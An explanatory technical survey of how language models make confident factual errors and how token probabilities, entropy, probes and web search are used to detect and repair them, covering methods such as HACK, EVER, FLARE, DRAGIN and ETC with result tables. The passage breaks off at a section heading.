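When the base version of Mistral 7B answered TriviaQA questions with the child prompt, about 20% of its errors had a token probability above the threshold of 0.5. The share of errors above the threshold ranged from 10% to 40% across the setups. The post-trained version of Mistral was more overconfident, with about 20% of its errors at 0.9 or higher. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 made errors with about the same certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more.

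In one example, the post-trained Mistral had correctly named Scholastic as a publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. After the child prompt, it instead named the author, J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99. Semantic entropy was almost zero, so that measure also failed to detect the error.

Some of the answers counted as errors are doubtful cases, however. In one of the six examples they print, the researchers mark "species richness" as wrong for the number of species in an area, although it is the standard term. In another, they mark Molly Parker as wrong for the mother in *Lost in Space*, but she played the role in the 2018 remake. The researchers removed many near-matches with automatic rules, but such cases suggest that the true share of confident errors is somewhat lower than they report.

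Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the confident errors were just noise. For the base Mistral on TriviaQA, 28% of the confident errors that occurred with either prompt occurred with both, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. But the least certain errors overlapped by 23%, so most of this consistency was not specific to confident errors. The difference was larger for the post-trained Mistral, with an overlap of 36% for confident errors and 14% for the least certain ones.

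### Separating knowledge from certainty

The follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), sorts errors by whether the model's parameters encode the right answer and how much confidence the model assigns to the wrong one.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Does not know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

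The study tests knowledge with the same six attempts. To check this test, the researchers used steering, which changes a model's activations during generation. They added the average difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers to push the model towards correct ones. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known answers, but only 5% to 7% of other errors.

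The follow-up also used more ordinary prompts, some asking for accurate answers and others imitating requests from real users. The models got 3% to 14% of known answers wrong, depending on the model, questions and prompt. Mistral normally placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when told to stick to the facts.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known answers were made with certainty above the threshold, depending on the model, question set and measure. For the base Mistral model, the share was 18% on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions when certainty was measured by token probability, and 11% and 20% when it was measured by semantic entropy.

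The researchers then tested ways of making a model withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. Prompts that asked the model to reconsider, or otherwise tried to make it more truthful, caught the fewest confident errors. Methods based on certainty did somewhat better, but much worse than they did on errors in general, partly because the test selects errors made with high certainty. Probes did best, and were almost as accurate on confident errors as on errors in general. Training a probe on extra examples of confident errors improved the result by 1% to 5%.

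### What a threshold can still catch

If 20% of errors have a confidence above the threshold, a detector that flags only answers below it can catch at most 80% of errors. To flag the wrong answer "J.K. Rowling" at a probability of 0.99, the detector would also have to flag every answer with a lower probability, correct or not.

Token-level confidence is still somewhat useful despite confident errors. In both studies by Simhi and colleagues, correct answers had higher certainty on average than errors, although many correct answers also had low certainty.

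Both can be true, as the Mistral test with the child prompt shows. It produced 691 errors and 18,916 correct answers. If 20% of the errors and, say, 80% of the correct answers were above the threshold, only 0.9% of the answers above it would be wrong, compared with 13% of those below. A low probability would still be a useful warning, even though a high one would not guarantee a correct answer.

### How common confident errors are in ordinary use

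The shares of 10% to 40% and 9% to 43% apply only to errors on questions the model could answer, and the prompts were designed to cause such errors. Simhi and colleagues call this a main limitation of *HACK*, because errors that occur naturally may have other causes. Even its seven groups of "realistic" prompts include the Alice-Bob story.

The study's figures suggest that most errors come from missing knowledge. Out of 100 TriviaQA questions, the base Mistral failed all six attempts on about 32. It could correctly answer about 65, but gave wrong answers to roughly 3 of these because of the realistic prompts. Fewer than one of those 3 errors would be confident. The study did not measure how many of the other 32 errors were confident guesses.

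Xu and colleagues included all errors and used ordinary question prompts. In five models, 21% to 32% of the errors on TriviaQA and 24% to 38% of those on Natural Questions had a higher probability than the average correct answer. Confident errors are therefore common even without a misleading prompt, at least on test questions with short answers. But these figures are weak evidence of how common they are in long answers or everyday conversations.

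Wording also seems to matter in ordinary use. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, rephrased questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. For 62% of these questions, at least one change of wording, instruction or sampling settings produced the right answer. However, this is a much weaker test of knowledge than six correct answers out of six. For the typical question in this group, Llama answered only 13% of the paraphrases correctly, and Gemma only 17%.

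Most of the evidence on newer models concerns measures other than token-level confidence. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models usually stated lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, but their confidence in wrong answers was often still high. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) used two GPT-6 models to judge whether other text contained hallucinations. The models' wrong judgements were most common at the highest level of confidence.

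Reasoning before answering may make confident errors harder to detect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match, so agreement between samples was weaker evidence that an answer was right. In some cases, a higher log-probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with reasoning on.

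### Signals that catch some confident errors

A model's activations can contain information that its output probabilities do not. Kim and colleagues compared detectors on errors that persisted however they phrased the question. Of the seven methods that estimate uncertainty, those that read activations detected these errors best. On average, the seven methods missed about a third of the persistent errors, and half of those that remained when the model was allowed to say "I don't know". The study calls an answer confident if it expresses no doubt, so these figures don't measure token probability directly.

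Researchers disagree about how far activations can help. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that the information needed to separate right from wrong answers is often missing even from activations, and notes that probes generalise poorly. The good results in *HACK* come from errors on questions whose answers the model knew, where activations are most likely to contain a trace of the right answer. In the surname experiment, where the model had only a strong association to rely on, probes failed along with the other detectors.

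A second model can help detect a confident error if it does not share the first one's mistake. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scores an answer with a second model's token probabilities. In one example, the second model gave a low probability to "1942", a wrong date that the first had written with confidence. On MMLU, this score had a higher AUROC than the first model's entropy in 12 of 15 model pairs.

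Different models sometimes make the same errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance. The same was true of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The sample is small, and faulty questions may explain some of the matches.

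Requiring several models to agree also discards many correct answers. Xu and colleagues accepted an answer from Llama 3.1 8B only if three other models supported it. Confident errors fell from 7.3% to 1.2% of all questions, but correct answers fell from 69% to 31%.

Looking up the facts avoids this loss. When the researchers instead gave 20 relevant passages to Llama for each question, confident errors fell to 2.6% and correct answers rose to 88%. But external information corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors that Kim and colleagues studied. They suggest that it helps only if it contains the fact the model is missing.

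## Checking and repairing each sentence before the next is written

When a chatbot gives a token a low probability, a system can look up the doubtful fact and correct it before the chatbot writes any further. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that pauses after every sentence, checks the details to which the model gave low probability, and repairs the sentence if a check fails. The model then continues from the repaired text. The share of false sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%, but the system also searches the web, so the token probabilities may account for only a small part of the improvement.

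### The steps, with one example

Varshney and colleagues mainly used GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003, since replaced), which supplied token probabilities. The same model performed every step except the web search. Their diagram shows the process for an article about the baseball player Rick Mahler.

1. The model writes one sentence. It says that Mahler was a Major League Baseball pitcher, born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida.
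2. A second prompt asks the model to list the key concepts in the sentence. It returns "Major League Baseball", "pitcher", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida".
3. The system scores each concept by its lowest token probability. In the example, "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida" are the suspect ones.
4. The model turns each suspect concept into a yes/no question: "Was Rick Mahler born in 1953?" and "Was Rick Mahler born in Jupiter, Florida?"
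5. The system searches the web, through Bing, for text that bears on each question.
6. The model reads the search results and answers. It says yes to the year and no to the place.
7. The model rewrites the sentence using the search results as evidence. Mahler's birthplace becomes Austin, Texas.
8. The system adds the repaired sentence to the prompt, and the model writes the next one.

For the second step, asking the model worked better than the two standard language-processing tools the researchers also tried. A named-entity program missed "physician" and "neurologist" in a sentence about the doctor John Russell Reynolds, and a keyword program picked out words like "born" and "grew".

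The diagram shows both questions side by side, but in the experiments the system checked one concept at a time, starting with the least probable, and repaired the sentence as soon as one check failed. If "Jupiter, Florida" had the lowest score and failed its check, the system would not have checked the year.

### How well low probabilities pointed to errors

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for articles on 150 topics in sport, music, politics and other fields. They avoided obscure subjects by choosing topics from the longest Wikipedia articles. Using web searches, they labelled the first five sentences of each generated article as true or false themselves, and counted a sentence as false if they could find nothing to support or contradict it. They also labelled the individual concepts, and false concepts had a probability about 0.15 lower on average than true ones.

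They measured how well this difference identifies false sentences using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold loosens from catching no errors to catching all of them. The area was 0.568 when they scored each sentence by the lowest probability among all its tokens, and 0.623 when they used only the tokens of its key concepts. Guessing would score about 0.475, the share of sentences that were false. Ignoring the other words therefore improved the score, but only to about 0.15 above guessing.

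The minimum token probability did better as a score for single concepts than the mean or the normalised product, which can both hide one low-probability token.

### Detection and repair

Varshney and colleagues tested the checking procedure separately, applying it to every concept regardless of probability. They compared web search with "self-inquiry", in which the model answers the yes/no questions from memory.

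| | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| False concepts caught | 46% | 88% |
| True concepts wrongly flagged | 25% | 32% |
| False sentences caught | 64% | 86% |
| True sentences wrongly flagged | 39% | 48% |

The 88% recall that the researchers highlight comes from running a web search on every concept. Searching nearly doubled the share of false concepts caught but also caused somewhat more false alarms. Almost half of the true sentences failed at least one check.

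These false alarms did little damage, because the evidence usually supported what the sentence already said. Repair introduced errors into only 3.06% of the true sentences that the check had flagged, and it corrected 57.6% of the false ones. For example, GPT-3.5 described William J. Flanagan, Jr. as the head of a financial firm in New York, and the repaired sentence correctly called him a retired four-star admiral.

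Many failed repairs fixed one mistake and left another. GPT-3.5 wrote that the motorcycle racer Freddie Frith was born in London in 1929 and began racing in 1951. The repair corrected his birthplace and birth year but changed the start of his career to 1935 instead of 1930. Stopping at the first failed check may contribute to this, because the system then has evidence about only some of the details. Another repair turned a false sentence about Harry S. Kennedy into a true one about John F. Kennedy.

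### Results of the complete system

The fall from 47.5% to 14.5% comes from running all the steps together, using token probabilities to choose what to check. Two smaller studies used the same procedure.

- With Vicuna 13B, false sentences fell from 56% to 18%. This test covered only ten topics, or 50 sentences.
- On 50 questions from HotpotQA, which require linking two facts, GPT-3.5 got 54% wrong. Solved examples in the prompt reduced this to 50%, adding the results of one web search to 38%, and checking each step of the answer to 26%.

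In the second study, the gap between a single search and the full procedure is six questions out of 50.

A third study checked and corrected the user's question, without using token probabilities. It collected 50 questions with false premises, such as why Mars has three moons, all of which GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly. With search results in the prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 24% correctly. When it first used the results to correct the question, it answered 76% correctly.

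### What the token probabilities contributed

Varshney and colleagues didn't compare the complete system with one that checks every concept or one that checks concepts at random, so their results don't show how much the probabilities helped.

Checking only selected concepts saves work, but it cannot catch more errors than checking them all. A sentence contained 3.27 concepts on average, so checking every concept takes eight or nine calls to the model and about three searches, before any repair. Checking one concept takes four calls and one search. Selective checking can also prevent some false alarms, but those rarely led to a spoiled sentence. Its main benefit is therefore likely to be fewer calls and searches, though the researchers report neither the threshold they used nor the number of searches it saved.

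How much checking the system can skip depends on how many missed errors are acceptable. The results of Obeso and colleagues show that a strict threshold on token probability misses most errors in long answers. A system that checks what it flags can use a much looser threshold, since a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary search. But as the threshold loosens, the system comes closer to checking everything.

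The separate tests also do not explain the whole improvement. If the system checked every concept in 100 finished sentences, of which 47 or 48 were false, it would catch about 41 of the false sentences and fix 23 or 24 of those. It would also make about one true sentence false. About 25 sentences would then be false, compared with the 14 or 15 that the complete system left.

One possible reason for the difference is that the model made fewer new mistakes when it continued from corrected text. Another is that the search results, which the system can keep in the prompt, also helped with later sentences. The study doesn't separate the two.

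### Whether one error leads to another

Varshney and colleagues argue for correcting each sentence before the next is written, because errors spread to later sentences. In the articles they studied, a sentence was more often false if an earlier one was false, and this pattern grew stronger from the second sentence to the fifth.

This could also happen without one error causing another. A model that knows little about a baseball player is likely to get both the birthplace and the career record wrong. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change an early statement and see what the model writes next.

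Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, took biographies of 183 people, made the first sentence of each less accurate, and had GPT-4o continue from it. In one case they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day.

| Supported facts | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original first sentence | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
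| Altered first sentence | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The planted errors had almost no effect on later accuracy. In unaltered biographies, an error made the next fact slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no measurable effect on the facts after that. Zhao and colleagues conclude that long answers become less accurate mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows well. But a wrong birth date is a weak test of whether errors spread, since little else in a biography depends on it. A wrong profession or nationality might cause more errors later in the text.

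Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers to SimpleQA questions in which a wrong fact led to at least one further claim. The answers came from three models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, which is close to what Varshney's system does after a repair. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

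Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much as correcting it did. Among the 97 answers where the model continued in both cases, 55% had no later errors after the correct fact and 61% had none after the new wrong one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Part of the improvement probably arose because the researchers selected answers with further claims attached to the mistake, and almost any new continuation would tend to contain fewer errors. The models also gave the right answer in only 2 of 111 cases when asked separately. On obscure questions like these, correcting one fact doesn't provide the information the model needs to get the next one right, so the system has to keep checking.

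Errors may spread more from one claim to the next in larger models. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared neighbouring claims in long answers that contained both true and false ones, which partly controls for the difficulty of the topic. With the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.71 times for the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model still made fewer errors overall. After a true claim, about 29% of its next claims were false, which implies roughly 50% after a false one. Some of this clustering could come from harder passages within an answer, such as those about an obscure period in someone's life.

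Chakrabarti also found that entropy rose at the start of a false claim but lost half of that rise within a token. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, and these later errors outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one. This is a better argument for checking early than the spread of errors alone, because a system that relies on the model's uncertainty has a better chance of catching the first mistake than the ones that follow.

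### Checking every concept without token probabilities

*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) keeps the sentence-by-sentence design but drops the token probabilities. Its system lists all the factual concepts in a new sentence, turns each into a yes/no question and checks them in parallel. The model must explain its reasoning before choosing one of three verdicts.

- "True" means that the evidence supports the concept.
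- "False" means that the evidence contradicts it, and the model revises the detail.
- "Not Enough Information" means that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and the model rewrites the whole sentence.

EVER then checks the new sentence again. If it still contains something the evidence can't confirm, the system marks it "not sure" in a long text, or declines to answer a short question. The third verdict, that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, lets the system avoid treating missing evidence as proof of an error. When people examined 300 such verdicts, 11% were mistakes because the evidence did settle the matter. In 65%, the evidence didn't mention the point, and most of the rest required further inference or were matters of opinion.

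Kang and colleagues tested EVER on biographies of 183 people and used the automatic fact-checker FactScore to measure the percentage of supported claims. They compared EVER with RARR, a method that searches for evidence and edits the text after the answer is complete.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 36.8 | 71.8 |
| EVER, answering from memory | 46.7 | 75.2 |
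| RARR, web search after writing | 37.8 | 74.3 |
| EVER, web search during writing | 76.9 | 94.5 |
| Documents supplied before writing, no checking | 79.4 | 92.7 |
| Documents supplied before writing, plus EVER | 86.4 | 95.8 |

EVER did very well without any token-level signal, which supports the view that evidence from the web accounts for most of the improvement in such systems. Supplying documents before the model started writing was also about as effective as searching while it wrote. When GPT-3.5 Turbo already had the documents, EVER added only 3 points.

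One round of repair was usually enough. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 94.5 after one round, 95.2 after three and 93.8 after four.

### Repair during writing and after it

The large gap between EVER and RARR may not be due only to repairing text during writing, because the two methods also differ in how they generate questions about the text, how much evidence they gather and how readily they rewrite it. RARR tries to preserve the original answer, which limits how much it can correct. EVER's lead over Chain-of-Verification, which also revises a finished draft, was much smaller. With an older 65-billion-parameter Llama model and no web search, EVER scored 72.9 and Chain-of-Verification scored 71.4.

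*Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) gives a closer comparison of checking each sentence and checking the whole answer. A version of Mistral 7B trained to recognise false statements did the checking, and GPT-4o rewrote whatever failed. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, when the models answered from memory. The score measures whether the answer contains the correct facts, and the last two columns give the average number of tokens GPT-4o wrote in repairs.

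| Model that answered | Original score | Whole answer repaired | Each sentence repaired | Tokens, whole answer | Tokens, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 114 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 117 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 34.8 | 29.6 | 29.4 | 100 | 62 |

Repairing answers sentence by sentence reduced the amount of rewriting by about 40% but did not make the answers more accurate. In Ko and colleagues' formal description, the sentences to check all come from the model's original answer, and only the checker and the rewriter receive the earlier repairs. If the system worked this way, the comparison can't show whether continuing from corrected text prevents later errors.

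A repair system built for a weak model can make a stronger model's answers worse, as both kinds of repair did with GPT-4o. After repair, all three models had nearly the same score, which suggests that the result depended on the rewriting and hardly at all on the original answer. The rewriter received no new evidence, and the much smaller checking model had probably flagged many of GPT-4o's correct statements. When GPT-4o had five relevant passages to answer from, repair lowered its score by only about 1 point.

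*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested several models working in sequence, comparing a check at every hand-off with a single check at the end, using the same tools. Checking at every hand-off reduced the share of errors that survived by 42.2 percentage points. Each model rewrites the previous one's text, so a plain factual claim gradually becomes part of a broader conclusion that is harder to check. A chatbot writing a single answer doesn't rework its earlier sentences, so the benefit would probably be smaller. The early checks also lowered the final text's score for internal consistency from 4.44 to 3.93.

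### Systems from 2026

Several recent systems still check an answer only after it is complete. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes one that writes six or seven sentences from memory, checks each claim against medical guidelines and rewrites the refuted ones in up to three rounds.

Systems that repair an answer after writing it often delete doubtful claims. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a checker marked 3,014 of 7,926 claims for repair. The system accepted 913 rewritten claims, replaced another 459 with text from the source, and deleted the remaining 1,642. Deletion raises the share of true statements in an answer but leaves the reader with less information.

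Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FastDC*, use token probabilities to decide whether a finished answer needs repair at all. The model writes ten further answers to the same question, and the system calculates:

$$\text{score} = A \times \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} d_i$$

A is the average negative logprob of the original answer's tokens, and $d_i$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 2, how much the i-th extra answer differs in meaning from the original. If A is 0.3 and the average difference is 0.2, the score is 0.06. If all ten extra answers have the same meaning as the original, the score is 0, even if the original's tokens were improbable. Like semantic entropy, this score misses any mistake that the model repeats every time.

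When an answer has a high score, the model writes search questions, reads the evidence for each and edits the answer where necessary. FastDC speeds up this process without trying to make it more accurate. For example, it cancels unfinished extra answers once they can no longer change the decision. With Qwen2.5 14B, it cut the average time to a final answer by 34% for short answers and 18% for long ones.

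*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) returned to checking during writing, but for mathematics. While the model keeps writing, ordinary algebra software tests whether the two sides of each completed equation agree for sample values. If the test fails, the system deletes whatever came after the faulty step and adds a note that the two sides don't match. The model then tries again without being given the right answer.

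They tested three open models on 2,700 problems, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% |

The checks increased the number of tokens by only 6% to 7%. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers with a detectable mistake and hardly changed among the others. For the largest model, about 82% of the net gain came from problems it could already solve on some attempts but not all. Pointing out a mistake therefore helped most when the model was able to correct it.

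None of these 2025 and 2026 systems uses low token probabilities to choose which details to check during writing, so they don't replicate the result Varshney and colleagues obtained with GPT-3.5. The mathematical system would gain little from such a filter, because each of its checks takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Checking a name or date usually requires a search and more model calls. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the versions of EVER that searched for evidence took about two minutes per biography, so skipping details with high token probabilities could save much more time.

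## Searching for documents when confidence drops

When a token's probability is low, a system can also search for relevant documents and give them to the model before it writes the final version of the sentence. Supplying a model with retrieved documents is called retrieval-augmented generation. The usual version searches once, using the user's question as the query. This works when the question makes clear what information the answer needs. However, a summary of Joe Biden's life might need a page about his education that a search for his name does not return.

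### How FLARE works

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents FLARE, a method that can search for documents again before each new sentence. It uses two thresholds on token probability, θ and β.

1. The system searches with the user's question, and the model writes the first sentence with the results in its input.
2. The model drafts the next sentence without any documents.
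3. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the draft becomes part of the answer.
4. If any token falls below θ, the system turns the draft into a search query.
5. The new documents replace the old ones in the model's input, and the model writes the sentence again. The process then returns to step 2.

The draft is a useful query because it shows what the model is about to write, but it may contain the mistake that the search should correct. In the paper's example, the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", when he attended the University of Delaware. A search for the whole sentence could return pages about the wrong university.

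FLARE has two ways to avoid this. It can mask every token with a probability below β, which might leave "Joe Biden attended" as the query. Or it can give each doubtful phrase to GPT-3.5 Turbo and ask for a question that the phrase would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" If there are several questions, FLARE merges their search results into one list. The two methods performed about equally well.

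The researchers usually set θ to 0.8 and β to 0.4. With these settings, a token with a probability of 0.6 triggers a search but stays in the query.

FLARE does not check whether a draft sentence is true, whereas Varshney and colleagues checked finished sentences against the web. If it flags a correct sentence, it runs an unneeded search and writes the sentence again. A confident error stays in the answer because none of its tokens falls below θ.

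### Where FLARE's gains came from

The researchers tested FLARE with GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). Their main test used 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, which require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. For example, to say why the founder of Versus died, a model has to identify him as Gianni Versace and then find out that he was shot. The table gives the exact match score, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer.

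| When the system searches | Query | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 28.2 |
| Once, before writing | The question | 39.4 |
| Every sentence | Previous sentence | 39.0 |
| Every 16 tokens | Previous 16 tokens | 43.2 |
| When the model writes a search command | The model's own query | 42.4 |
| When the model asks itself a sub-question | The sub-question | 47.8 |
| Every sentence | Draft of the next sentence | 48.8 |
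| FLARE | Draft with doubtful tokens masked | 51.0 |

Most of FLARE's advantage comes from using the next sentence as the search query. When the system searched at every sentence, querying with the next sentence scored 48.8, while querying with the previous sentence, which often concerned a different person or fact, scored 39.0. Masking doubtful tokens in the query raised the score from 48.8 to 51.0, or about 11 more correct answers out of 500. Raising the masking threshold to 0.6 gave 50.6.

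These two changes account for the whole rise from 39.0 to 51.0, so using token probabilities to decide when to search seems not to have improved accuracy on these questions. It did save searches, since accuracy stopped rising once the system searched for more than about 60% of sentences.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, choosing when to search mattered more. GPT-3.5 got 72.9% right without searching and 68.6% with one search, probably because some of the documents were irrelevant. FLARE, with θ lowered to 0.4, got 77.3%, but its accuracy fell when it ran searches for more than half of its sentences. The test had only 229 questions, so FLARE's lead over not searching is about ten answers.

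The gains on long answers were smaller. On ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions, exact match was 33.8 without a search, 40.0 with one search and 41.3 with FLARE. On summaries of subjects from the open web, a factual consistency score was 47.1 without a search, 52.4 with one search and 53.4 with FLARE.

Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain on two other datasets. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations, replies are about 20 tokens long, which may be too short to need several searches. ELI5 asks open-ended questions that need in-depth answers, and even a single search did not help significantly. The researchers attribute this partly to the difficulty of scoring such answers and of getting models to base them on the documents.

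### FLARE on open chat models

FLARE's thresholds do not carry over from one model to another. *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reran FLARE with the chat versions of Llama 2, leaving out the initial search. Satisfactory results were hard to get, and the researchers suspect this was because the models were poorly calibrated. They therefore searched for the best θ and settled on 0.006 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02 for the 13-billion-parameter model, far below the 0.8 that had worked with GPT-3.5.

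Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, also got poor results with FLARE. They tested it on four sets of questions with two Llama 2 chat models and Vicuna 13B. It scored lower than the same model without search in 9 of the 12 combinations.

Their own system, DRAGIN, keeps the idea of searching when the model is uncertain, but changes both the trigger and the query. A low probability on an unimportant word can trigger an unnecessary search in FLARE. DRAGIN therefore gives each token a score that also depends on how much the rest of the text relies on it:

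$$S_i = H_i \times a_i \times s_i$$

Here $H_i$ is the entropy at token i, and $a_i$ is the largest attention weight on token i from any later token. The last factor, $s_i$, is 0 for common function words such as "the" and 1 for all other words.

Suppose the model writes "Notably, she was born in 1816", with "16" as a separate token. If "16" has an entropy of 1.20 and a later token gives it an attention weight of 0.6, its score is 0.72. "Notably" might have an entropy of 2.0, but if no later token gives it a weight above 0.1, its score is at most 0.20. The score for "in" is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, only "16" triggers a search.

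Because of the attention factor, DRAGIN cannot score a token until the model has written some of the text after it. When a score exceeds the threshold, the system cuts the text off at that token, searches for documents, and has the model continue from there with those documents in its input.

DRAGIN builds the query from words that come before the doubtful token. It picks the words to which that token gives the highest attention weights and keeps them in their original order. If an earlier sentence names the painter as Anna Berg, the query might be "Anna Berg born", even though the current sentence only says "she". The query therefore leaves out the doubtful year.

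The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. IIRC is a reading comprehension test in which the supplied passage lacks some of the information needed to answer the questions. The StrategyQA column gives accuracy and the others give exact match, all as percentages.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 18.7 | 22.3 | 65.0 | 16.8 |
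| One search | 24.5 | 26.3 | 65.4 | 19.6 |
| Search every sentence | 27.0 | 26.7 | 65.5 | 17.1 |
| FLARE | 22.4 | 18.0 | 65.5 | 13.8 |
| DRAGIN | 30.4 | 31.4 | 68.9 | 18.5 |

DRAGIN did best on three of the four sets, but a single search was slightly better on IIRC. With the smaller Llama 2 model, DRAGIN also scored lower on StrategyQA than the model did without searching.

Su and colleagues tested the trigger and the query separately. With the last complete sentence as the query for every method, DRAGIN's trigger scored 18.7 on IIRC and FLARE's scored 12.8. With DRAGIN's trigger for every method, DRAGIN's query scored 31.4 on HotpotQA and FLARE's scored 26.2, but FLARE's query still did better than the last sentence or the whole text. FLARE's main weakness with these models was therefore its choice of when to search.

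Raising DRAGIN's threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 had little effect on its exact match score on HotpotQA, which stayed between 29.3 and 30.4. The choice of search engine mattered more. The main experiments used BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Replacing it with SGPT, which compares meanings, lowered exact match by 1.6 to 5 points. DRAGIN needs the model's attention weights, so it cannot run on a commercial chatbot that does not supply them.

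### Searching before the wrong token

A system that waits for a very uncertain token can search too late. In *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2025) had three experts examine 100 of DRAGIN's answers to 2WikiMultihopQA questions. In 33% of them, the model had written wrong tokens before the search. DRAGIN cuts the text off at the token that triggered the search, so earlier mistakes remain in the answer and can mislead the model.

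Their system, ETC (Entropy-Trend Constraint), watches how entropy changes from token to token. It calculates the second difference, which measures how sharply the trend itself is changing:

$$\Delta^2 H_i = H_{i+2} - 2H_{i+1} + H_i$$

If three successive tokens have entropies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the entropy rises first by 0.1 and then by 0.6, so the second difference is 0.5. For entropies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the second difference is 0 because the rise is steady. ETC can therefore react to a sudden increase even if the entropy is not yet high. It ignores function words when calculating the sequence.

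A single odd token could cause a large second difference, so ETC takes a weighted average of the latest value and the one before it, giving less weight to whichever is further from the average of all second differences so far. It searches when the size of this smoothed value, positive or negative, reaches a threshold that the researchers chose using validation data. Suppose the second differences are 0.1, 0.0, 0.2 and then 1.3, which average 0.4. The 1.3 is 0.9 from the average and the 0.2 is 0.2 from it, so their weights are 0.18 and 0.82. The smoothed value is 0.40, so ETC would not search if the threshold were 0.5. ETC builds its queries in the same way as DRAGIN.

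The table shows the average of all the scores on 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA, StrategyQA and IIRC, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.257 | 0.310 | 0.285 |
| One search | 0.271 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| FLARE | 0.236 | 0.295 | 0.217 |
| DRAGIN | 0.307 | 0.320 | 0.355 |
| ETC | 0.344 | 0.420 | 0.376 |

ETC was the best method for all three models. It averaged 1.29 searches per question, fewer than FLARE (1.59) and DRAGIN (3.31). With Llama 3, the newest of the three models, a single search at the start beat both FLARE and DRAGIN. Li and colleagues suggest that badly timed searches can disrupt a more capable model's answer.

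The second difference contributed little. With Llama 2 7B, a version of ETC that used only the change in entropy from one token to the next scored 0.341, almost as much as the full system's 0.344. Removing the smoothing lowered the score to 0.334. Most of the improvement over DRAGIN therefore came from tracking changes in entropy, with or without the second difference.

ETC searched 8.64 tokens earlier than DRAGIN on average, and 22% of its searches were late, compared with 33% of DRAGIN's. The experts also judged 79% of ETC's searches redundant, compared with 95% of DRAGIN's. The paper defines a search as redundant if the model could have answered correctly without it. But the models answered fewer than 20% of these questions correctly without searching, so the redundancy figures probably include searches that failed to improve the answer.

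### Reducing the delay

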